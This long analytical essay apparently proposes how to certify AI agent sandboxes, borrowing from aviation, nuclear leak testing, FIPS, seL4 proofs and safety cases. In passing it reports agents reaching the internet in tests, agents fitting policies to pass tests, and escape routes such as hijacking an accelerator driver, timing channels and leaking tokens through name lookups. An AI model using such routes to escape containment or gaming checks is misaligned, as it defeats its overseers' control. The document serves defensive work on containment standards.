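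ROCA is the best-known flaw in FIPS-validated hardware, but the validation process can also introduce flaws. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) cites a certified YubiKey, a secure login device, that was weaker than the consumer model. Its maker, Yubico, disclosed in 2019 that the self-tests required for certification left behind predictable data, which the device then used in place of some of its first random numbers.

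### The aviation target and what supports it

Passenger aircraft are supposed to be far more reliable than anyone can show by flying them. For each system failure that could cause a catastrophe, American and European regulators require that no single fault can bring it about and that it is "extremely improbable". Their guidance puts that at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure has a simple origin. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the allowance among them:

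(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

For hardware, engineers can support the number with measured failure rates and arithmetic. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But software fails when an input triggers a design mistake, not because it wears out, and a second computer running the same program has the same mistake. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish the number either.

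Aviation regulators therefore stopped asking for a failure rate for software. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, sets out what developers have to do instead, and warns that meeting a software level doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is at level A, which has 71 objectives. Someone other than the developer has to check 30 of them. The team has to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and justify any code that can't be traced to a requirement.

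Level A also sets a demanding measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For every decision in the program, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose reverse thrust is available if the pilot pulls the lever and there is weight on the left or the right wheels. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Lever pulled | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Reverse thrust |
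|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the lever differs between the top two rows, so the lever caused the change. Comparing other rows shows the same for each set of wheels. These comparisons are strong evidence that the code matches its requirements, but they don't show that the requirements are right.

The evidence applies to a particular computer. A developer who changes the processor, or the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, has to analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests on the new machine. In modern aircraft, many applications share one computer. DO-297, another RTCA document, divides the approval of these shared systems into steps. The regulator can accept the shared computer, then each application, then the combined system and finally its installation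 in the aircraft. A manufacturer can reuse the evidence from the early steps in another aircraft, but it has to redo the later steps.

This only works if the computer keeps its applications apart. DO-297 calls for robust partitioning, meaning an application can't alter another's memory, use up its processor time or block its devices, even if it malfunctions. Partitioning that held on older chips may not hold on newer ones. The cores of a multicore processor share memory and internal connections, so an application on one core can delay an application on another. European regulators published guidance on this interference in 2022, and the American regulator followed in 2024. Both expect developers to find and control it on the specific processor they use. By that standard, a supplier who moved an agent sandbox to another chip would need evidence that the partitioning still held.

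An aircraft's type certificate, which approves the design, has no expiry date. Changes to the design need further approval, and a major change generally has to meet the latest rules. Countries recognise each other's approvals through bilateral agreements, though they usually still do a lighter check of their own.

### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have the staff to check every detail of a new airliner. US law lets it authorise the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Boeing certified the aircraft as a change to a design the FAA first approved in 1967.

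The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

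The software did what its requirements specified, so DO-178C testing would not have revealed the problem. The error was in the assessment behind the requirements, in which Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not examined how pilots would react to the multiple alarms a failed sensor would trigger at once.

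Boeing also changed MCAS during development, increasing how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing didn't send the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. Rules for reopening an approval existed, but they failed because the people who would have applied them never learned how much MCAS had changed.

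Delegation also puts the manufacturer's employees in a difficult position. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA had perceived undue pressure. Congress passed a law in December 2020 requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and giving the FAA more say over who acts on its behalf.

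The crashes also strained mutual recognition. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Europe's regulator then reviewed the repaired design itself and allowed the MAX to fly again in January 2021, two months after the United States did.

### Leak tests for reactor buildings

A reactor's containment is a building, usually of steel or steel-lined concrete, meant to hold in radioactive gas after an accident. Under Appendix J of the US regulation 10 CFR Part 50, the operator must measure how much it leaks. The plant's licence conditions set an allowable leak rate, Lₐ, as the percentage of the building's air by weight that may escape in 24 hours. This rate is often well under 1 per cent and depends on how much radiation people nearby would receive. The operator tests at Pₐ, the highest pressure calculated for the accident the building has to withstand.

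The whole-building test (Type A) works like this. Workers seal the building, pump in air until it reaches the test pressure and wait for the temperature to settle. They then track the mass of air inside over many hours, using the gas law

m = pV ÷ RT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. If the allowable rate is 0.1 per cent a day and the air is at about 300 kelvin (27°C), an error of only 0.3 degrees in the average temperature would look like the whole of the permitted leak. Operators therefore need many sensors spread around the building.

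Reactor operators also have to prove that the measurement works. After the main test, workers must open a small leak of known size and check whether the instruments detect it. The result counts only if the measured change matches the added leak to within a quarter of Lₐ. An AI containment laboratory could use a planted fault of this kind.

Component tests check for leaks where pipes, cables and doors go through the wall. Type B tests cover seals, airlocks and electrical penetrations, and Type C tests cover the valves that shut off pipes. Under the original rules, leakage had to stay below 75 per cent of the allowable rate for the whole building and below 60 per cent for the tested components combined, to leave room for deterioration before the next test. Operators also record how much a component leaked before they repaired it, which shows how well it had been working in service.

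At first, operators of US nuclear plants tested the whole containment building about three times in ten years. In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began letting plants with good results wait longer between these tests, and the interval may now be as long as 15 years. If an operator replaces or modifies part of the containment boundary, it has to test that part again whatever the schedule. A good result doesn't transfer to another reactor, even one of the same design, because much depends on how workers built and maintained the individual building. Each country's regulator licenses its own plants, and there is no system of mutual recognition like the one for Common Criteria.

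Component tests detect most leaks. A 1995 study for the Commission concluded that only about 3 per cent would be detected by a whole-building test alone. Both kinds of test can miss damage that develops slowly between tests. In 2009, a visual inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found a small hole through the steel liner. A piece of wood left in the concrete during construction had caused the liner to rust.

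The test's most serious limit is that it assumes a particular accident, so a leak rate measured at Pₐ gives no assurance about an accident that exceeds that pressure. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the pressure in at least one containment rose well above its design value, and hydrogen escaped and exploded in the surrounding buildings.

### Wear, random faults and adversaries that adapt

Some of these practices depend on how physical parts fail. A valve seal hardens over years, so a run of passed leak tests is a fair reason to test it less often. An agent sandbox can fail without any gradual weakening, because a better model may escape from one that hasn't changed since its last test. A good record is therefore a poor reason to test a sandbox less often.

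Reactor engineers can also use physics to calculate the peak pressure in a specified accident, although pressures at Fukushima exceeded the calculated peak. No such calculation exists for how ingenious an AI agent can be. The attack scores in Common Criteria are the nearest substitute, but they cover only attackers that evaluators can imagine or hire.

The idea of an allowable leak rate applies only partly to AI containment. The harm from leaking gas grows roughly with the total amount that escapes, so a regulator can permit a small total. The bank could perhaps allow a small amount of data to leak through name lookups, if nothing valuable fitted into it. But the repository token is only a few dozen characters long, so even a small leak could expose all of it.

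Aviation's safety target is an average over flights on which nobody is deliberately causing the worst combination of faults, as an adversary would. Robust partitioning is more useful for AI containment because it has to hold whatever the application does. But avionics engineers mostly test it against software that crashes, takes too long or writes to the wrong address. They deal with deliberate interference under a separate standard, DO-326A.

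Other practices are useful whatever the reason a product fails. Specifying the exact version, listing assumptions about its surroundings and retesting any part of the boundary that has changed are as useful against an attacker as against corrosion. The reactor operators' deliberate leak checks the instruments, so it works whatever causes a real leak, as long as that leak resembles the planted one. The lesson of the 737 MAX is more important when there is an adversary, because the adversary can exploit a change that the manufacturer considered too small to report.

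Composite evaluation adapts best, because its evidence expires as attacks improve. A FIPS certificate, by contrast, normally lasts five years, and certified products can be slow to adapt to new threats, even widely expected ones. Browsers already use encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, but only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst had collected by December 2026 covered either of the two main algorithms for it.

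A calendar date is a crude way to decide when evidence is too old. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that findings about AI companies should carry explicit assumptions and lapse automatically once a key one no longer holds.

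## What evidence a shared standard would need

A laboratory that attacks a sandbox can only report on the attacks it tried. For some parts of a sandbox, engineers can prove that no attack of a certain kind will succeed. A shared standard could accept such proofs alongside test results, but the certifier would need to know what each proof assumes.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is an open-source operating system kernel, small enough for its developers to prove mathematically that it keeps programs apart. They wrote a specification, in formal logic, of everything the kernel may do. They then proved that the kernel's C code never does anything else. For some versions, automatic tools also proved this of the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. In terms of possible behaviours:

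binary ⊆ C code ⊆ specification

If the specification never lets one program change another's data without permission, the running kernel can't let it happen either. The developers proved this property, called integrity, and also proved that a program can't interfere with another's access to resources or learn its information without permission. Software called Isabelle/HOL checked the main proofs line by line, so nobody has to rely on the mathematicians to have checked them correctly.

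The seL4 project reports that its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code have had no functional defects since the developers completed the first proof in 2009. That is the developers' own count, but outsiders got a similar result with CompCert, a compiler with the same kind of proof. Researchers who had found errors in every other compiler they tested spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and could not make its development version produce wrong code.

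seL4's record is less perfect outside the proofs. Developers have found defects in its versions for multicore processors and for the virtualisation features of x86 chips. Cloud servers normally depend on both, so a certificate that said only "seL4" might cover software about which nobody had proved anything.

Even for the verified versions, the proofs hold only under certain conditions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out those on hardware and timing, and the seL4 project's summary of its proofs adds one on configuration:

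- *Hardware.* The processor works as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm chips are correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state. No device with direct access to memory misbehaves.
- *Configuration.* Whoever builds the system hasn't given isolated programs permission to write to each other's memory. In some versions, a verified tool can set up these permissions from a written description.
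- *Timing.* The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels. Two programs on one processor may share a cache, for example, and one of them can sometimes infer what the other has been doing from how long its own memory reads take.

Researchers are working on the third gap. Sison, of UNSW Sydney, explains that the attempt to prove the absence of such timing leaks relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The proof would apply only to chips that honour that contract, so even a perfect proof may not transfer to another chip. Sison also says that developers reading seL4's manual would expect more than the proofs have so far established. A buyer who reads only the summary on a certificate could also overestimate what has been proved.

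A standard couldn't require proofs like seL4's for a whole agent sandbox, because most sandboxes depend on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. But the standard could require every supplier to provide a list of assumptions as explicit as seL4's, whether the supplier's evidence is a proof or a test.

### Proofs about a policy

Proving something about a policy is much easier, because a policy is usually far shorter than a kernel. Let P(r) mean that the policy permits request r, and B(r) mean that r is inside the boundary the operator intended. A policy prover looks for a request that satisfies

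P(r) and not B(r)

If no such request can exist, everything the policy permits is inside the boundary. If one does exist, the prover can display it.

Suppose the bank's package library is at packages.example, and the policy permits any website name that ends in those characters. A tester tries the library's address, which works, and a dozen unrelated sites, which the gateway blocks. A prover would find that the policy also permits "otherpackages.example", which a stranger could own.

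Google released a prover of this kind for its Common Expression Language, which developers use to write policies. It relies on Z3, an established program for solving logical formulas. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a reason ordinary tests may become less reliable. Agents now write policies, and an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests, so that the policy passes them all but fails on real requests.

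NVIDIA's OpenShell also has a policy prover. According to NVIDIA, it checks whether "modeled permissions" stay within boundaries that the operator has defined, and either confirms that they do or identifies an action that exceeds them. The runtime's supervising component enforces the policy separately. HotHardware reported that this component can use the prover to verify the safety of agents' actions, which could suggest a broader role than NVIDIA describes, with the prover checking each action as it happens.

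A policy proof therefore doesn't cover flaws in the supervisor, which could let through a request that the policy forbids. It also can't show that the operator drew the right boundary. In OpenAI's July tests, a prover could have confirmed that agents were permitted to contact only the package service. The agents would still have reached the internet, because the prover's model of the permissions didn't include what the package service could do.

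### Safety cases and the hazards they miss

Someone has to explain how the proofs and tests together support the containment claim. Developers in other safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The bank's supplier might claim that no agent can obtain the repository token. It would argue that the token could reach an agent only through the sandbox's files or through a reply from the service that attaches the token to requests. As evidence, it would supply the results of searching the files and testing the service. The certifier could then see why each piece of evidence was included, which is hard to work out from test reports alone.

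OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

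To test containment, OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training, after checking that this is safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends attacking every service the model could touch, such as an internet cache. This second recommendation is a direct response to July, when the package service was the weak point. But the guidelines cover only this stage of training, so they would not give the bank a safety case for a finished coding agent.

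In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

The main objection to safety cases is that a developer can write a persuasive one that overlooks a hazard. Suppose the bank's build server also writes the repository token into a log that the agents are allowed to read. The supplier's search of the sandbox and its tests of the service are sound, but the claim is false because the agents have a third way to reach the token. Repeating the same tests wouldn't reveal it.

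In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel near a very hot pipe. He found that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

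Supporters of safety cases reply that someone independent should challenge each case. An outsider who makes their own list of hazards may think of the build server's log. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria, so that they don't just confirm the methods a company has chosen. There is recent evidence that independent review works. OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

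The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not done the job properly. A certifier should therefore ask to see a list of hazards that the challenger wrote before reading the developer's. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by a company, so for now independent challenge is better at finding hazards a developer missed than hazards it hid.

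### A certification file for one agent service

Suppose the bank's supplier wants a single certificate for its coding agents at cloud providers A and B, on x86 and Arm processors, which makes four installations. The file below is an invented example, and no existing scheme requires all of it. The last column gives the nearest established practice.

| Item | Doubt it removes | Who should produce it | Established practice |
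|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped claim | What does "contained" mean here? | The supplier, in a standard form | Common Criteria security targets |
| Configuration record | Is the tested system the one in use? | The supplier and both cloud providers | Tested environments in FIPS 140-3 |
| Attestation | Did the machine start the approved software? | The chip makers or providers sign it; the bank checks it | Confidential computing |
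| Policy proof | Does the policy permit something nobody tested? | The supplier; a laboratory repeats it | Policy provers, though they are new for agents |
| Adversarial tests | Can a capable agent get past the controls? | An independent laboratory | Attacks by human experts |
| Planted-fault drills | Would anyone notice a breach and stop it? | A laboratory plants the fault; the supplier responds | The known leak in reactor tests |
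| Tamper-resistant logs | Did someone change the record afterwards? | The runtime writes them; an outside party holds a check value | Security and financial logging |
| Incident history | Has this boundary, or a part of it, failed before? | The supplier, the providers and earlier evaluators | Aviation incident reporting |
| Exclusions | Which risks does the bank still carry? | The supplier drafts them; the certifier accepts or refuses | Assumptions in Common Criteria |
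| Recertification triggers | Is the evidence still current? | The certifier sets them; everyone reports changes | Change rules in FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria |

The claim has to name all four installations so that the certifier can accept three and refuse the fourth. For a different kind of protection, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that developers report on each major way they deploy a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

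OpenShell already supplies part of the configuration record. NVIDIA says an operator can list every revision of a sandbox's policy and retrieve the one in effect, along with a hash to verify it. SC Media's commentary suggests also recording where the evaluator keeps the evidence. The cloud providers have to add the hypervisor version, which the supplier usually can't see. Attestation then connects this record to the machines in use.

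For the policy proof, the bank should write the intended boundary itself. If the supplier writes both the policy and the boundary, it can make the proof succeed by loosening the boundary. One proof can cover the gateway's policy in all four installations, but each provider's own firewall rules need a separate proof or test.

The laboratory also has to report its adversarial tests separately for each installation. Suppose it carries out 75 attacks on each of four installations and none succeeds. The supplier could truthfully advertise 300 runs without a breach, which would put the breach rate below 1 per cent if the installations were identical. But a flaw in provider B's hypervisor would affect only the runs at B. For any single installation, 75 runs without a breach support a limit of only about 4 per cent. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet,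 escape and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a good method to copy, although a certifier would want someone other than the supplier to run the tests.

A drill should time the whole response, because the last step can be fast even when the steps before it are slow. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in research work within 35 seconds of an order. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A supplier with the same targets might take an hour to give an order that takes effect in 35 seconds. OpenAI has since added an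 automatic stop for models that its monitors detect reaching the internet. That should be faster, but a drill would have to confirm that the monitors detect an unannounced connection.

To make a log tamper-resistant, the runtime can chain its entries with hashes, just as an attested machine chains its start-up measurements. Changing one entry then changes every hash after it. If the supplier sends the bank the latest hash each evening, the supplier can't later rewrite that day's log without the bank noticing. OpenAI's proposal recommends another established method, write-once storage, for the transcripts of agents' activity. NVIDIA advertises that OpenShell's logs can stay entirely on the operator's premises. That helps confidentiality, but the operator would hold the only copy and may have a reason to alter it. Sending out only the hash solves this without revealing the log. Neither hash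 chaining nor write-once storage helps if the runtime never recorded an event.

The certifier can't rely on the supplier alone for the incident history, because a shared component may have failed at another company. SC Media's commentary suggests that a useful notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any activity on outside networks, and the evidence still missing. Singh reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A certifier could check an operator's account against the accounts of affected organisations like these.

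The supplier in the example excludes attacks by the cloud provider's staff and flaws in the processor. The certifier should print these exclusions on the certificate, next to the claim, and tell the bank what it has to do about each. A bank that can't accept the risk of attacks by the provider's staff might insist on confidential virtual machines.

### Changes that would reopen the file

AI developers already have some triggers for reviewing their safety reports. Under EU rules, OpenAI commits to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It also has to revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or a new integration raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But those reports assess the model, and a containment certificate would need triggers for changes to everything around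 the model.

OpenAI's experience in August shows why a trigger can't depend only on changes to the sandbox. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It extended its monitoring requirement to all use of Astra with tools, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until staff moved them to better-protected environments. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it validated its safeguards. The evidence for the old environments was no longer good enough for that model, even though the environments were no weaker than before.

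For the bank's file, the triggers might look like this. They are again an illustration.

| Change | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|
| The supplier edits the network policy | The policy proof, and a check of what each installation can reach |
| The runtime has a new version | Attestation reference values, gateway tests, and attacks on whatever changed |
| The bank adopts a model more capable than the laboratory's strongest attacker | Attacks on every control that might contain an undiscovered flaw |
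| Provider B changes its hypervisor | Attacks on the two installations at B |
| The supplier attaches an accelerator | Attacks on the accelerator's driver, and a check of what memory the device can reach |
| Another operator reports a breach through a shared component | A search of past runs, with the certificate suspended if the fault applies |

The supplier won't see all of these changes. A cloud provider can update a hypervisor without telling its customers, so the certificate has to require the provider to report the update or make it visible through attestation. If every urgent security fix voided the certificate at once, suppliers would have a reason to delay fixes, so the certifier could let them install a fix immediately and give them, say, 30 days to produce the new evidence.

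### Seventy-two combinations or twelve components

A standard for the whole market would have to cover many more installations than the bank's four. With four models, three clouds, three chip families and two runtimes, there are

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72

possible combinations, or somewhat fewer if a cloud doesn't offer every chip. The British assessment of FIOR's gateway took just under six months. At that pace, a laboratory that evaluated one combination at a time would need almost 36 years.

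If laboratories could evaluate each component separately, they would need only 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12 component evaluations, plus one for each interface between components. If the only interfaces that matter are between models and runtimes (4 × 2 = 8), runtimes and clouds (2 × 3 = 6), and clouds and chips (3 × 3 = 9), there are 23 of them. That makes 35 evaluations in total, most of them much smaller than an evaluation of a whole system. But if components of any two kinds can affect each other, there are 53 interfaces and the total rises to 65, only seven fewer than the 72 evaluations needed to cover every whole system.

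The saving from separate evaluations is clearer when a new component is added. A fifth model would add 18 combinations, but separate evaluations would need to cover only one more component and, if only neighbouring layers interact, two more interfaces.

This saving depends on a condition: the guarantees have to compose. An evaluation of a component shows that it provides some guarantee G as long as some assumption A is true. Let E stand for the conditions that the containment claim states openly, such as honest staff at the cloud provider. The evaluator then puts the components in order, starting with the hardware, and checks that

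- E implies A₁;
- E and G₁ imply A₂;
- E, G₁ and G₂ imply A₃, and so on;
- E and all the guarantees together imply the containment claim.

The order matters because it prevents two components from relying on each other. Smart-card evaluators already work much this way when they certify an operating system on top of a certified chip. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for agent sandboxes across clouds. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat an evaluation of one part as if it covered the whole system.

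The seL4 proofs show how easily the condition can fail. Suppose a supplier builds a sandbox on a verified version of seL4 and then attaches an accelerator. The accelerator's own evaluation established that it keeps different users' work apart in its own memory. But accelerators can read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor. seL4's proofs assume that no such device misbehaves, while the accelerator's evaluation assumes that its driver software gives it only proper instructions. An agent that took over the driver could make the accelerator overwrite the kernel.

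Both evaluations would be correct, and the boundary would still fail, because the accelerator's guarantee doesn't imply the kernel's assumption. The seL4 project says that developers must formally verify the drivers of such devices for its proofs to still hold. Many servers have a hardware unit that restricts which parts of memory a device can reach. A supplier could rely on that unit instead of verifying the drivers, but the unit's settings would then be part of the boundary. Those settings may differ with the chip and the cloud provider's setup, so a laboratory would have to check them for each of the nine pairs of cloud and chip.

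## Who would certify, and whether to set a standard now

To certify the bank's four installations, an assessor would need access to the supplier's runtime, notice of hypervisor updates from two cloud providers, and details of memory protection from several chip makers. Some of these companies compete with each other, and none has to answer to the assessor.

### Why nobody certifies the whole stack

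NVIDIA's agent platform launched with more than 100 partners, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Cisco and Red Hat, but HotHardware noted that AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta were not on the list. HotHardware attributed their absence to competition with NVIDIA over AI chips. It gave no source, and Microsoft joined even though it also designs AI chips, so the reason for the absences remains unknown.

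By October some of the gaps had closed. IT-Online reported that customers could run agents from Google, Meta and OpenAI on OpenShell infrastructure. The announcement named neither AMD nor Intel. Integration means the products work together, but a certifier would also need Google to commit to sharing attack results for its hypervisor and Intel to commit to reporting changes in its processors.

Suppliers also have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A laboratory's report on provider B's hypervisor might describe code that competitors would like to see and an attack that nearly succeeded. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details should stay confidential. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and giving the public a redacted report. Smart card laboratories already pass restricted reports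 to the next evaluator, so secrecy alone needn't prevent certification. But the bank would have to trust the auditor's judgement about evidence it can't see.

Products also change faster than standards. The United States published FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and didn't approve its successor until 2019. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by the end of September it had published results for GPT-6 Astra. A standard can stay current if the form of the claim stays stable and the attack methods are in a separate document that experts revise every few months.

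The lack of authority is harder to solve. A financial regulator can give orders to the bank, and the bank can put conditions in its supplier's contract, but neither can normally make a chip maker open its designs. The European Union has gone furthest in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors directly oversee the largest cloud providers as critical suppliers to banks. But that oversight concerns the resilience of financial services and doesn't extend to every model developer or chip maker in an agent's stack.

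### An open platform or government guidance

A supplier-led platform is the quickest route, because the software already exists. In July 2026 NVIDIA formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools. Tech Wire Asia (2026) listed Microsoft, SpaceXAI, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation among its first partners. The large banks BBVA and Santander are exploring NVIDIA's reference architecture as a framework for agent safety, according to IT-Online. If enough customers adopted one runtime, its policy format and logs could become common without a standards body.

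Even if suppliers use a common product, there is still no common measure of how well their containment works. A supplier using gVisor behind its own gateway might have a better boundary than one using OpenShell, and the bank would have no way to tell.

Robotics has a precedent for giving a supplier part of the certifier's job. Six certification bodies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise an inspection laboratory run by NVIDIA as part of their certification process. A similar arrangement for agents would use NVIDIA's expertise, but NVIDIA would then produce evidence about whether the system was safe while also selling the runtime's preferred hardware.

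Governments have less to sell and can bring rivals together, but the practices that NIST and its partners published in October are voluntary and have no pass mark. Newsday (2026) reported that a June order allows US federal agencies to vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release the framework behind this process. Some secrecy may be justified in national security work, but a confidential method can't become a shared standard because suppliers can't design for it and a second laboratory can't repeat it.

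*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), released in October with 420 signatories, recommends that organisations disconnect cyber-capable models from the internet by default. It also calls for an international body to standardise containment for the harder cases, in which a model has some access to the outside. The body would collect reports of containment failures and eventually publish them. This register would help certifiers find out whether a shared component had failed elsewhere. The letter doesn't specify who would compel companies to report, and a voluntary register would probably miss the worst cases.

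### The White House accord and binding law

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three largest clouds, did not sign. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) pointed out that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. A company could apparently keep its pledge by having an auditor review its safety procedures, without having anyone test a sandbox by attacking it.

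State laws deal with parts of the auditing problem. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's registry deals with who the auditors are. An audit duty could create demand for auditors, and a registry could help the bank find one. Neither measure is known to prescribe a test of the boundary around an agent, so an Illinois auditor in 2028 would still need a containment standard from elsewhere. Without one, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same sandbox.

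The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models adequately against cyberattack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported that the EU's technology chief considers the Act sufficient.

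It isn't sufficient for containment yet. The duties fall on the model's developer, but the bank's boundary also depends on a runtime, two clouds and several chips that other companies control. "Adversarial testing" in the Act means testing the model, and even an excellent result wouldn't show that a particular sandbox could hold it. But the Act has a place for a containment standard. Until European bodies publish a harmonised standard, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, so the Commission wouldn't need a new law to give some containment tests legal weight.

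Other proposals would create the assessors first. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a US bill under which experts outside the laboratories would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. It argues that the bill would also create a market for independent verification. That would address the shortage of people able to test a sandbox, but they would still have to agree on what to test.

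None of these measures is known to require a containment test with a published method and a pass mark. Law has the authority that the other routes lack, but it needs a technical standard to refer to.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop in training, follow the decisions about it and speak to staff. This access could reveal containment evidence that an outside laboratory would never see. For example, an evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have asked why staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the first alert.

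Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes the awkwardness of Anthropic paying Accenture while arguing that someone else should. In AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic explains that the work is urgent and that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

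Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which includes the condition that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. The letter doesn't name Accenture, but a joint business group seems to fail that condition unless it is very small. This isn't evidence that Accenture would soften a finding, but if it published a mild report, the bank couldn't tell whether Anthropic's containment was good or Accenture was protecting a valuable partnership.

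The letter's other conditions would make such a report easier to trust. Evaluators would control their own conclusions, and companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property. Evaluators would also need funding that continued after an unflattering report. The signatories mention AEF-1, a set of standard terms for how evaluators work with companies, which some evaluators have begun to adopt. Those terms would make a containment test more credible, but someone would still have to write the test.

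Even a non-profit may not convince everyone that it is independent. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as former White House adviser David Sacks point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide.

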